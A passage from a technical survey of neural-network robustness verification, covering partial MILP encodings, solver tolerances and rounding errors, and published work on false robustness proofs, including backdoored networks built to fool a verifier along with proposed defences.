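Liao and colleagues prove that making that one neuron exact lowers the maximum by at most the score. The proof starts from the LP's solution, corrects the neuron's output, and passes the change forward by the three rules above, leaving everything else unchanged. If the resulting point satisfies the constraints of the partial MILP in which that neuron is exact, the new maximum is at least the target's value at that point. That value is the old maximum minus the score, so the maximum falls by at most the score.

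This argument holds for neurons in the layer just before the target. For neurons two layers back, it is incomplete without a proof that the corrected z_b stays within b's own bounds. The corrected z_b does stay within them if they are no tighter than the LP's bounds, but the method is meant to compute tighter ones.

A small network shows what can go wrong. Take an input x between −1 and 1, with

y₁ = max(0, x),  y₂ = max(0, x)  and  y₃ = max(0, 2x),

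and let always-on neurons in the second layer carry these three outputs to the target, y₁ + y₂ − y₃. The LP's maximum is 1, at x = 0, where y₁ and y₂ are both 0.5, so the score for y₁ is 0.5. Now add a second-layer neuron with pre-activation y₁ − y₂ + 0.01x. Since y₁ and y₂ are really equal, its exact bounds are −0.01 and 0.01. Making y₁ exact then forces y₂ down with it, and the maximum falls to about 0.02. The improvement is 0.98, almost twice the score.

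A wrong score can only lead to a poor choice of X, since any X gives valid bounds.

The guarantee also covers only one neuron at a time. Liao and colleagues say that a small score means a neuron is unnecessary, which is too strong once X contains several neurons. In the earlier example that maximises max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂), the LP returns 3 and the true maximum is 2. The LP's optimum has x₁ = 1 and any value of x₂. If the solver returns x₂ = 1, the first neuron has no residual and a score of 0, while the second has a score of 1. Making either neuron exact alone leaves the maximum at 3, because the LP has an optimum where that neuron is already correct. Making both exact gives 2, so the neuron with a score of 0 is necessary.

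In practice this risk is limited, because the verifier always encodes a minimum number of the highest-scoring neurons exactly, whatever their scores. It can encode up to three more exactly, but only if they score above 0.01.

### How well the score chooses neurons

Liao and colleagues tested the choice of X on CNN-B-Adv, a convolutional CIFAR-10 network with 16,634 ReLUs and more than two million parameters. For one image, they encoded up to 30 neurons exactly and measured the average width of the bounds in the fourth layer. With 4 binary indicators, the solution-aware score was as accurate as Huang and colleagues' heuristic with 24, and with 10 it matched the global score with 22. Results were similar for a second image, where the advantage over the global score was even larger, and Liao and colleagues report the same pattern for other images.

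On the first image, they also compared partial MILPs with the full MILP, using time limits of up to 2,000 seconds. Stopping the solver early is sound as long as the verifier uses the bound proved so far, not the best solution found. They tested only the output furthest from being verified and used the same hidden-layer bounds in every run. The partial MILP gave a better bound than the full one at every time limit, and reached it more than ten times faster. Similarly, on a smaller MNIST network, encoding six neurons exactly narrowed the bounds to an average width of 2.80 in 21 seconds, while the full MILP took 407 seconds to reach that width.

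The full MILP would eventually give the tightest bound, but it does worse under a time limit because the solver spends time on many indicators that hardly affect the answer.

Another experiment supports the concern that a single relaxed solution can mislead a search. Liao and colleagues made the 45 neurons with the highest solution-aware scores exact and varied only the order in which Gurobi split them. All three orders gave the same bound. Gurobi took 252 seconds with its own order, 251 with the order given by the global score, and 448 with the order given by the solution-aware score. Liao and colleagues explain that the solution-aware score is accurate for only one branch of the search, whereas Gurobi adapts its order to each branch. The solution-aware score is therefore useful for choosing which neurons to make exact, but not the order in which to split them.

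### Hybrid MILP and the undecided images

Hybrid MILP, the verifier built on this method, first runs α,β-CROWN for 10 seconds (30 on the larger networks), then applies partial MILPs to the images still undecided.

MNIST 5×100 shows how much room there was for improvement. The network classifies 99 of the first 100 test images correctly, but attacks with ε = 0.026 find adversarial examples for some of those, so at most 90% of the images can be robust. α,β-CROWN verified 33% with a 10-second limit and 40% with a 2,000-second limit, which still left half of the images undecided. A full MILP also verified 40%, even with a 10,000-second limit.

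The next table gives the share of images left undecided on the six hard networks, with the average time per image in brackets. Refined β-CROWN uses a full MILP to tighten the bounds of some neurons before branch and bound.

| Network | α,β-CROWN, 2,000 s limit | Refined β-CROWN | Hybrid MILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100 | 50% (1,026 s) | 13% (92 s) | 13% (46 s) |
| MNIST 5×200 | 46% (930 s) | 9% (80 s) | 8% (71 s) |
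| MNIST 8×100 | 58% (1,163 s) | 21% (102 s) | 15% (61 s) |
| MNIST 8×200 | 54% (1,083 s) | 16% (83 s) | 8% (78 s) |
| MNIST 6×500 | 50% (1,002 s) | Does not scale | 10% (402 s) |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 20% (373 s) | Does not scale | 11% (417 s) |

Hybrid MILP reduced the undecided share from 20–58% to 8–15%. The middle column shows that, on the four smallest networks, a verifier that tightened the intermediate bounds with MILPs before branching already achieved most of the improvement over α,β-CROWN. Partial MILPs are faster and make similar tightening feasible on larger networks.

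The table shows that reducing relaxation error lets the verifier decide more queries, but the undecided share does not measure how often relaxed solutions are spurious. An undecided image may be robust, with bounds too loose to prove it, or it may have a genuine adversarial example that the attacks missed. Each undecided image also counts only once, however many spurious candidates the verifier refuted before giving up, and the verifier may have refuted thousands for an image it eventually verified.

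The results also come from only six hard networks, with 100 images for each. Liao and colleagues chose the number of indicators by experiment to keep the running time reasonable. Every partial MILP ran on Gurobi, and a different size of X might work better with another solver. The comparison of ways to choose X rests largely on one image. The times come from different hardware, a graphics processor for α,β-CROWN and 20 CPU threads for the partial MILPs. On a seventh network, trained to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN left no undecided images for the partial MILPs to resolve.

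### Other ways to save binary variables

A partial MILP uses fewer binary indicators but introduces some relaxation error. Other methods reduce the number of indicators without introducing any error. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (Plate, Hahn et al., 2025) distinguishes methods that change how a network is trained from those that work on an existing network. Training for stable neurons, which belongs to the first group, can save many indicators, but verification often has to be done on a network that is already trained.

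For an existing network, tighter bounds can show that more neurons are stable, and a layer in which every neuron is stable can be merged with the next one without loss. Pruning, which deletes connections with small weights, also makes the problem smaller, but it changes the function the network computes, so a proof about the pruned network doesn't automatically apply to the original.

Xu, Zhang and Du (2026), in *SART*, propose a different saving, the sign-absolute reformulation. (This Xu is not the Xu cited above for adjusting the slopes of lower lines.) They write the ReLU as

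max(0, z) = (z + |z|)/2

and ask when |z| needs a binary variable. In the last hidden layer, each neuron affects only the quantity being bounded. If the solver is minimising that quantity and the neuron's weight is positive, the solver pushes |z| down to its correct value by itself, so no binary variable is needed. With a negative weight, the solver would make |z| as large as it could, and a binary variable has to stop it. For a maximum, the signs are reversed.

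The triangle relaxation already gives this result without absolute values, which is why Liao and colleagues' score is 0 for a negative weight. In effect, the reformulation is a partial MILP that excludes from X only neurons that cannot affect the answer.

The main claim, a 50% saving in binary variables, applies only to the last hidden layer, and only when the variables are counted across both the lower-bound and upper-bound problems, because each neuron then needs a binary variable in one problem instead of both. A robustness query needs only the maximum of the margin, so the saving is the share of unstable last-layer neurons with a negative weight, which could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

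Xu and colleagues also claim that no complete encoding can use fewer binary variables unless P = NP, and that the earlier layers need one for every unstable neuron. This cannot be true of every network. In the constant network, y₁ = max(0, x) is on exactly when y₂ = max(0, −x) is off, so one indicator a can encode the first neuron's state and 1 − a the second's. P ≠ NP doesn't rule out such savings, because a problem with half as many binary variables can still take exponential time.

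Another claim is that worst-case computation is lowest when a layer's unstable neurons have equal numbers of positive and negative weights. With p positive and q negative weights, the worst-case computation for the two bounds together is 2^p + 2^q, which is smallest for a fixed total when p and q are equal. For a single bound, fewer binary variables mean less worst-case computation, regardless of the balance. Xu and colleagues say they have no empirical evidence that networks with balanced signs are easier to verify.

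In their experiments, the encoding helped modestly. On ten networks with 100 images each, it solved one to six more images per network than a standard MILP and took 1.8% to 23.5% less time on average, counting images that timed out. They state the standard encoding with a single constant M instead of separate l and u, so the gain over the tighter encoding of Tjeng and colleagues may differ.

The larger gains come from LayerABS, a verifier that combines the reformulation with a layer-by-layer method. It first tries DeepPoly's bounds. If they fail, it encodes the last two layers exactly and keeps DeepPoly's constraints for the rest. This is again a partial MILP, but X is chosen by layer instead of by score. If that fails too, LayerABS encodes the whole network exactly. On an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, the exact verifier of Tjeng and colleagues timed out on 47 of 100 images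 and LayerABS on 25. LayerABS timed out on 26 when it used the standard encoding instead of the reformulation. Across the six networks in this ablation, the reformulation reduced the average time by 2.8% to 8.6%, so most of LayerABS's advantage comes from encoding the network in stages.

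## Errors that remain when every indicator is binary

In exact arithmetic, a full MILP has no relaxation error because every unstable neuron has a binary indicator. Solvers typically use floating-point arithmetic, so they accept indicators that are within a small tolerance of 0 or 1 and inequalities that are slightly violated. These tolerances can let a neuron that should be off produce a positive output. Rounding also affects the verifier's other calculations and the deployed network, and it can lead a verifier to report that an unsafe network is robust.

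### What a solver accepts as 0 or 1

The integrality tolerance is how far a variable can be from a whole number while the solver still treats it as whole. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* gives a default of 0.00001, so Gurobi accepts an indicator of 0.00001 as 0 and one of 0.99999 as 1. AIMMS's *Integrality* gives the same default for IBM's solver CPLEX, and FICO's *MIPTOL* gives 0.000005 for the solver Xpress.

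The feasibility tolerance applies to the inequalities. By default, Gurobi accepts an inequality if its left side exceeds its right side by no more than 0.000001. Both tolerances are absolute, so they stay the same whether a variable ranges up to 1 or up to 1,000,000.

Setting the tolerances to zero doesn't solve the problem. CPLEX permits an integrality tolerance of 0, but IBM's *integrality tolerance* warns that round-off may still leave small deviations from integer values. AIMMS adds that if the tolerance is too small, CPLEX may wrongly report that a problem has no solution. That error is worse for a verifier than a slightly fractional indicator, because a verifier searching for an adversarial example reports the network as robust when the solver finds no solution.

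### How much a neuron can leak

Take a neuron with l = −1,000 and u = 1,000, and let the solver accept a = 0.00001 as 0. The big-M encoding's two upper limits become

y ≤ 1,000 × 0.00001 = 0.01  and  y ≤ z + 999.99.

If z = −3, the neuron should output 0, but these limits allow it to output 0.01. An outgoing weight of 50 turns this into an error of 0.5 in the next layer, which could easily change the sign of a margin.

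The output can also be too large when a neuron is on. If the solver accepts a = 0.99999 as 1, the second limit is y ≤ z + 0.01, so a neuron with z = 3 can output 3.01. In general, for an integrality tolerance τ, the residual is at most τu when the solver treats the neuron as off and −τl when it treats the neuron as on.

The leak is proportional to the bounds, so tight bounds are the best protection against it. The table uses a tolerance of 0.00001:

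| Upper bound u | Largest output of a neuron that should be off | Effect through a weight of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.000015 | 0.00075 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 500 |

For the neuron used throughout, with l = −0.5 and u = 1.5, the leak is 25,000 times smaller than the triangle's peak residual of 0.375. With bounds like these, it will rarely affect a verifier's result. AMPL's *Numerical accuracy*, written for users of its modelling language, recommends keeping big-M bounds within about ±10,000 and never letting them exceed the reciprocal of the integrality tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.00001, that limit is 100,000, and a bound that large gives a leak of 1. This is far too much for a classifier whose margins are often smaller than 1, though it may be acceptable in a factory-planning model.

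These figures are the largest leaks a solver would accept, and the actual leak will often be smaller. According to Gurobi, its solver does not deliberately look for solutions that exploit the tolerances. When the solver branches on an indicator and fixes it at exactly 0, the leak through that indicator disappears. A leak occurs only if the indicator's value in an LP solution happens to be close enough to a whole number that the solver accepts it without branching.

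Suppose z = x − 2 for an input x between 0 and 1, and the wrong class's margin is 50·max(0, z) − 0.3. The neuron is always off, so the true margin is always −0.3. But if the verifier uses −1,000 and 1,000 as its constants and requires only a margin of at least 0, then an output of y = 0.006 is enough, and the encoding allows it when the indicator is a = 0.000006. The solver can accept this as an adversarial example without branching. Interval arithmetic would have given bounds of −2 and −1 on z, which show that the neuron is stable and needs no indicator.

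### Small numbers and large weights

Tight bounds do less to limit errors from the feasibility tolerance. This tolerance applies to all four inequalities, including y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, so the output can also fall below max(0, z) by 0.000001, which a fractional indicator never allows. With an outgoing weight of 50, this contributes only 0.00005 to the next layer. However, dividing a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 1,000,000 and multiplying its outgoing weight by 1,000,000 leaves the network's function unchanged. A neuron with u = 1.5 and an outgoing weight of 50 then has u = 0.0000015 and an outgoing weight of 50,000,000. The integrality leak still contributes at most 0.00075 to the next layer, but a violation of 0.000001 now contributes 50.

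Gurobi advises users to choose units in which the tolerances are small compared with the variables, and to keep the coefficients within about six orders of magnitude of each other. The solver also treats any constraint coefficient below 10⁻¹³ in absolute value as zero, so if a network has a weight that small, the solver checks a slightly different network.

### Tighter tolerances and indicator constraints

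According to Gurobi's *IntegralityFocus*, reducing the integrality tolerance to prevent leaks often slows the solver a lot and has limited success. Gurobi instead recommends a setting that makes the solver look for solutions that remain nearly feasible when every integer variable is rounded to a whole number. This setting slows the solver modestly and makes leaks smaller and less frequent, but it does not always succeed.

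Another option is to remove the constants. Fang and Serra describe an encoding with indicator constraints, which state the two cases as logical conditions:

if a = 0, then y ≤ 0,  and  if a = 1, then y ≤ z.

The inequalities y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z do not change. No large number multiplies a small error in a, so if the solver enforces the first condition directly, the output of a neuron that should be off can exceed 0 by at most the feasibility tolerance. In the example with a weight of 50, the error falls from 0.5 to 0.00005.

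The disadvantage is that neither condition applies while a is fractional, so the relaxation has no upper limit on y except any bound the solver already has. The solver can recover the triangle only by computing big-M constants itself. According to Gurobi, indicator constraints may give more accurate solutions but often take longer to solve.

Indicator constraints also don't guarantee that the big-M constants are gone. According to AMPL, solvers with built-in support usually handle these constraints in a numerically stable way, but for other solvers AMPL converts them to big-M inequalities. In a reply to a user, Achterberg (2017), in *How to transform a big M into an SOS constraint in Gurobi?*, explained that Gurobi translates indicator constraints into linear constraints and special ordered sets, which are lists of variables of which only a limited number may be nonzero. For a ReLU, the list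 would contain y and y − z, only one of which may be nonzero. If the big-M constants are small enough, Gurobi turns these sets into linear constraints as well. This choice is sensible because small constants cause only a small leak, but a verifier's indicator constraints and its big-M encoding may then end up as the same problem inside the solver.

### False adversarial examples and false proofs

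A leak produces a false adversarial example. The solver returns an input x̃ whose margin is positive only because some neuron's output is slightly wrong, and running the real network on x̃ exposes the error. In the example above, the forward pass gives max(0, z) = 0 and a margin of −0.3. Gokavarapu's algorithm has a separate branch for this case. The verifier can then tighten its bounds or tolerances and solve again, or report that the query is undecided.

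A false proof of robustness is harder to catch than a spurious adversarial example, because the verifier returns no input to test on the network. Testing other inputs could reveal the mistake only by luck.

The integrality and feasibility tolerances mainly cause spurious adversarial examples. Like a relaxation, they add solutions without removing any, so a solver that applied them in otherwise exact arithmetic would never miss a real adversarial example. False proofs can come from rounding errors in the computed bounds l and u, since a value of u that is slightly too low excludes real behaviour of the network. If the true u is slightly above 0 and the computed one slightly below, the verifier treats the neuron as stable and deletes it. False proofs can also occur because the LP solver has a third tolerance, for optimality, which lets it stop too soon. By default, Gurobi may stop even if moving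 some variable could still improve the objective at a rate of up to 0.000001 per unit. If that variable can still move by 1,000 units, the objective could improve by another 0.001, so the true maximum margin could be positive when the reported one is negative.

Poor scaling can cause worse errors. Gurobi multiplied the units of the variables in a standard test problem by random factors, which should not change its optimum of about −4,497.3. With factors of up to 10⁷, the solver still found the right optimum but warned that its solution violated the constraints badly. With factors of up to 10⁸, it stopped almost at once and reported that the problem was infeasible or unbounded. In a search for an adversarial example over a bounded set of inputs, a verifier might have treated this result as proof that none exists.

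A solver can give contradictory answers even on a well-scaled problem if the problem lies on the boundary between feasible and infeasible. The conditions x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 10⁻¹⁰ cannot both hold, but x = 0 satisfies both within the tolerance, so a solver may report either that a solution exists or that none does. The answer can depend on the algorithm or on whether the solver simplifies the problem first. In verification, this can happen when the worst-case margin is almost exactly zero. Gurobi states that, for MILPs in general, it cannot prove mathematically that the solution it returns is optimal.

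### The network that actually runs

So far, "the real network" has meant a function on real numbers. A deployed network also rounds, so its outputs can differ from both the exact values and the solver's. Gurobi calculates in 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant decimal digits, while deployed networks often use 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 7. Converting an adversarial example from 64 to 32 bits can change each pixel by about 0.00000003. This may turn the solver's margin negative if it was only slightly positive, and may also push a pixel just outside the permitted range, which would make the example invalid.

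The order of addition also affects rounding error. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network* (2021), a presentation about a verifier for graphics processors, uses the sum 2⁻²⁴ + 1 − 1 as an example. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 2⁻²⁴ to 1 first rounds to 1, so the final result is 0, whereas cancelling the 1s first gives the correct answer, 2⁻²⁴. The absolute error grows with the size of the numbers, so 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 can be 0 or 1 depending on the order.

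Floating-point rounding makes a neuron's output depend slightly on the order in which its weighted inputs are added, and different processors and software libraries add them in different orders. The same weights can therefore give slightly different outputs on two machines, and an input can be an adversarial example on one but not the other. The forward-pass test is conclusive only for the implementation that runs it, so a verifier should run it with the same software, hardware and precision as the deployed network.

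### Wrong verdicts on ordinary networks

Reluplex and MIPVerify, the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, had already produced occasional incorrect results in large benchmarks. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) looked for such errors systematically. They trained one small convolutional network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, using standard robust training methods. For each dataset, they took 32 test images that MIPVerify had proved robust and adjusted their brightness until it could only just prove them robust. They then searched the permitted inputs for one that the deployed network would misclassify.

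They repeated the search for five ways of computing the convolutions in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The table shows how many of the 32 images had a wrong robustness verdict:

| Implementation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, PyTorch's default | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics processor, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics processor, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
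| Graphics processor, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

The search succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors, accounts for 32 of the successes. Each case pairs an image with an implementation, so the same image can count up to five times.

Jia and Rinard chose images at the edge of what MIPVerify could prove, where a tiny error can change the result. Most ordinary images are further from that edge, so the 82 cases do not mean that a quarter of the verifier's proofs are wrong. The experiment still shows that false proofs exist for networks that nobody designed to cause them, and that an attacker who controls only the input can find some.

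The incomplete verifier CROWN was less vulnerable to rounding error on the same MNIST network. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original images but for none of the adjusted ones. Its relaxation error is so much larger than the rounding error that it fails to prove robustness long before rounding could change the result. MIPVerify lacks this margin because its encoding is exact.

A verifier could create a buffer by requiring a margin clearly below zero, or by checking a slightly larger ball than the one it certifies. Jia and Rinard object that neither gives a guarantee, because nobody has shown how large the buffer must be. Whoever supplies the network can also scale its outputs so that a tiny error becomes a large one. When Jia and Rinard chose the weights themselves, they found wrong verdicts from CROWN too, for all five implementations. One cause is that verifiers fold stable neurons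 into the next layer, while the deployed network computes the two layers separately and rounds after each.

### Networks designed to mislead a verifier

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) studied how a malicious supplier could exploit rounding errors. They built small networks in which a rounding error completely changes the prediction, then used MIPVerify to check for adversarial examples. They tried 8,500 settings of the weights with each of three solvers, Gurobi, CPLEX and the open-source GLPK. An adversarial example existed in every case, yet all three solvers always reported that there were none. These networks had conspicuously large weights, but disguised versions fooled the verifier almost as reliably.

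They then added a hidden trigger, or backdoor, to the MNIST classifier for which Tjeng and colleagues had determined an adversarial error of 4.38% at ε = 0.1. A change to the image well within the permitted ball activates the backdoor and changes the predicted class, so the correct adversarial error was 100%. MIPVerify, running on Gurobi, still reported 4.38%, so all of its roughly 9,560 proofs of robustness were false.

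We can infer little from this result about ordinarily trained networks, whose weights are nothing like these. It matters when one organisation certifies a network supplied by another, because the supplier could plant such a flaw and has a reason to. Running the network on clean test images would not reveal the backdoor, because none of them activates it.

Using higher precision in the verifier would not be a reliable defence. Zombori and colleagues point out that an attacker could then design a network that relies on a rounding error in deployment, which the more precise verifier would miss. They propose adding a tiny random change to every weight before verification. An ordinary network hardly reacts to this, while a backdoor that depends on an exact cancellation does. They verified the clean classifier and the one with the backdoor after changes of three sizes:

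| Largest relative change in a weight | Adversarial error of the clean network | Test accuracy with the backdoor | Images for which the verifier found the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 4.37% | 97.25% | 75.85% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.38% | 98.11% | 91.03% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.38% | 98.11% | 98.3% |

The last column includes only networks in which the backdoor still worked after the change. In about half of cases, the change disables the backdoor permanently, and the verifier correctly finds nothing. Zombori and colleagues therefore suggest either verifying several altered copies or approving and deploying the altered network instead of the original. This adds little overhead, but they offer it only as a defence against their own attack and expect that other attacks are possible.

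### Rounding in the safe direction

A more general remedy is directed rounding, in which the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and the exact upper bound on z is 1.234. Rounding to the nearest number gives 1.23, which excludes some values that z can take. Rounding up gives 1.24, which is slightly loose but valid.

Some incomplete verifiers, including DeepPoly, already do this. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network* extends the approach to graphics processors, where the order of addition is hard to predict, by replacing the numbers being added with the next representable ones. For a complete verifier, Jia and Rinard suggest using a MILP solver that produces conservative bounds through directed rounding, and calculating l and u equally carefully. Such solvers existed in 2020 but were slow, and Jia and Rinard knew of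 no one who had used them to verify neural networks. The verifier would be only nearly complete, because it could not decide queries whose true margin is smaller than the accumulated rounding allowance.

A verifier can round safely in all its own calculations and still treat the network as a function on real numbers. Its proof is then correct for real arithmetic but may not hold for the deployed network, which rounds its results. The bounds must also allow for this rounding, which depends on the implementation. Allowances derived for ordinary sums may be too small for the Winograd algorithm or for processors that use 16-bit numbers. If the hardware can group the additions in many ways, the proof must hold for all of them. Jia and Rinard therefore ask that sound verifiers specify which implementations their results apply to.

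### Proofs that a separate program can check

A solver does not have to be trustworthy if it provides evidence that a simpler program can check. This evidence can be the input, for an adversarial example, or the set of constraint weights that proves an LP bound.

In the earlier example with t = 0.6, splitting the first neuron gave bounds of −0.1 and −0.6. When z₁ ≥ 0, the margin is (x + 0.5) − y₂ − 0.6, and the second neuron satisfies y₂ ≥ 2x and y₂ ≥ 0. Adding these inequalities with weights of 0.5 each gives y₂ ≥ x, so the margin is at most −0.1. In the other case, y₂ ≥ 0 alone gives the bound of −0.6. A reader can check both bounds without solving an LP or knowing how the solver found the weights.

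The weights don't need to be exact. If rounding in the solver produces 0.4999 and 0.5001, the first case gives y₂ ≥ 0.9998x, and the margin is at most 0.0002x − 0.1. Since x is at most 1, the margin is at most −0.0998, and the proof still works. The checker has to do its arithmetic exactly or with directed rounding, but it only adds and multiplies.

The main drawback is the size of the proof. The checker needs a set of weights for every case at which the search stopped, so a query with tens of thousands of branches needs tens of thousands of sets. The checker must also confirm that the cases cover every permitted input, that l and u are valid, and that every cutting plane follows from the constraints. A checked proof applies only to the theoretical network that was encoded, so the deployed network could still give a different result.

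### Exact arithmetic and quantised networks

Some MILP solvers work with exact fractions instead of rounded numbers. Jia and Rinard see three obstacles to using them for verification. Solving problems of this size exactly is likely to be too slow. The steps that build the encoding, including calculating the bounds, would also have to be exact. And the proof would apply only to a network that also computes exactly, but no deep-learning library they knew of supported exact computation.

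Quantisation instead changes the network so that rounding error cannot affect its result. Suppose every activation is a multiple of s₀ and every weight a multiple of s₁. Each product is then a multiple of s₀s₁, and so is the exact sum. If the implementation's total error is at most E and s₀s₁ > 2E, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of s₀s₁ recovers the exact value. With s₀s₁ = 0.01, for example, one machine might compute 0.3702 and another 0.3698, but both round to 0.37.

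The verifier then computes the same outputs as the deployed network, whatever the order of addition. But the network has to use a coarser set of weights and activations and round after each layer. An existing network would have to be converted first, and a proof about the converted network would not apply to the original. Binarised networks, the most extreme form, allow only two possible values for each weight and activation, and Jia and Rinard cite several verifiers for them that are both sound and complete. As of 2020, they considered robust training and verification much less developed for quantised networks than for ordinary ones.
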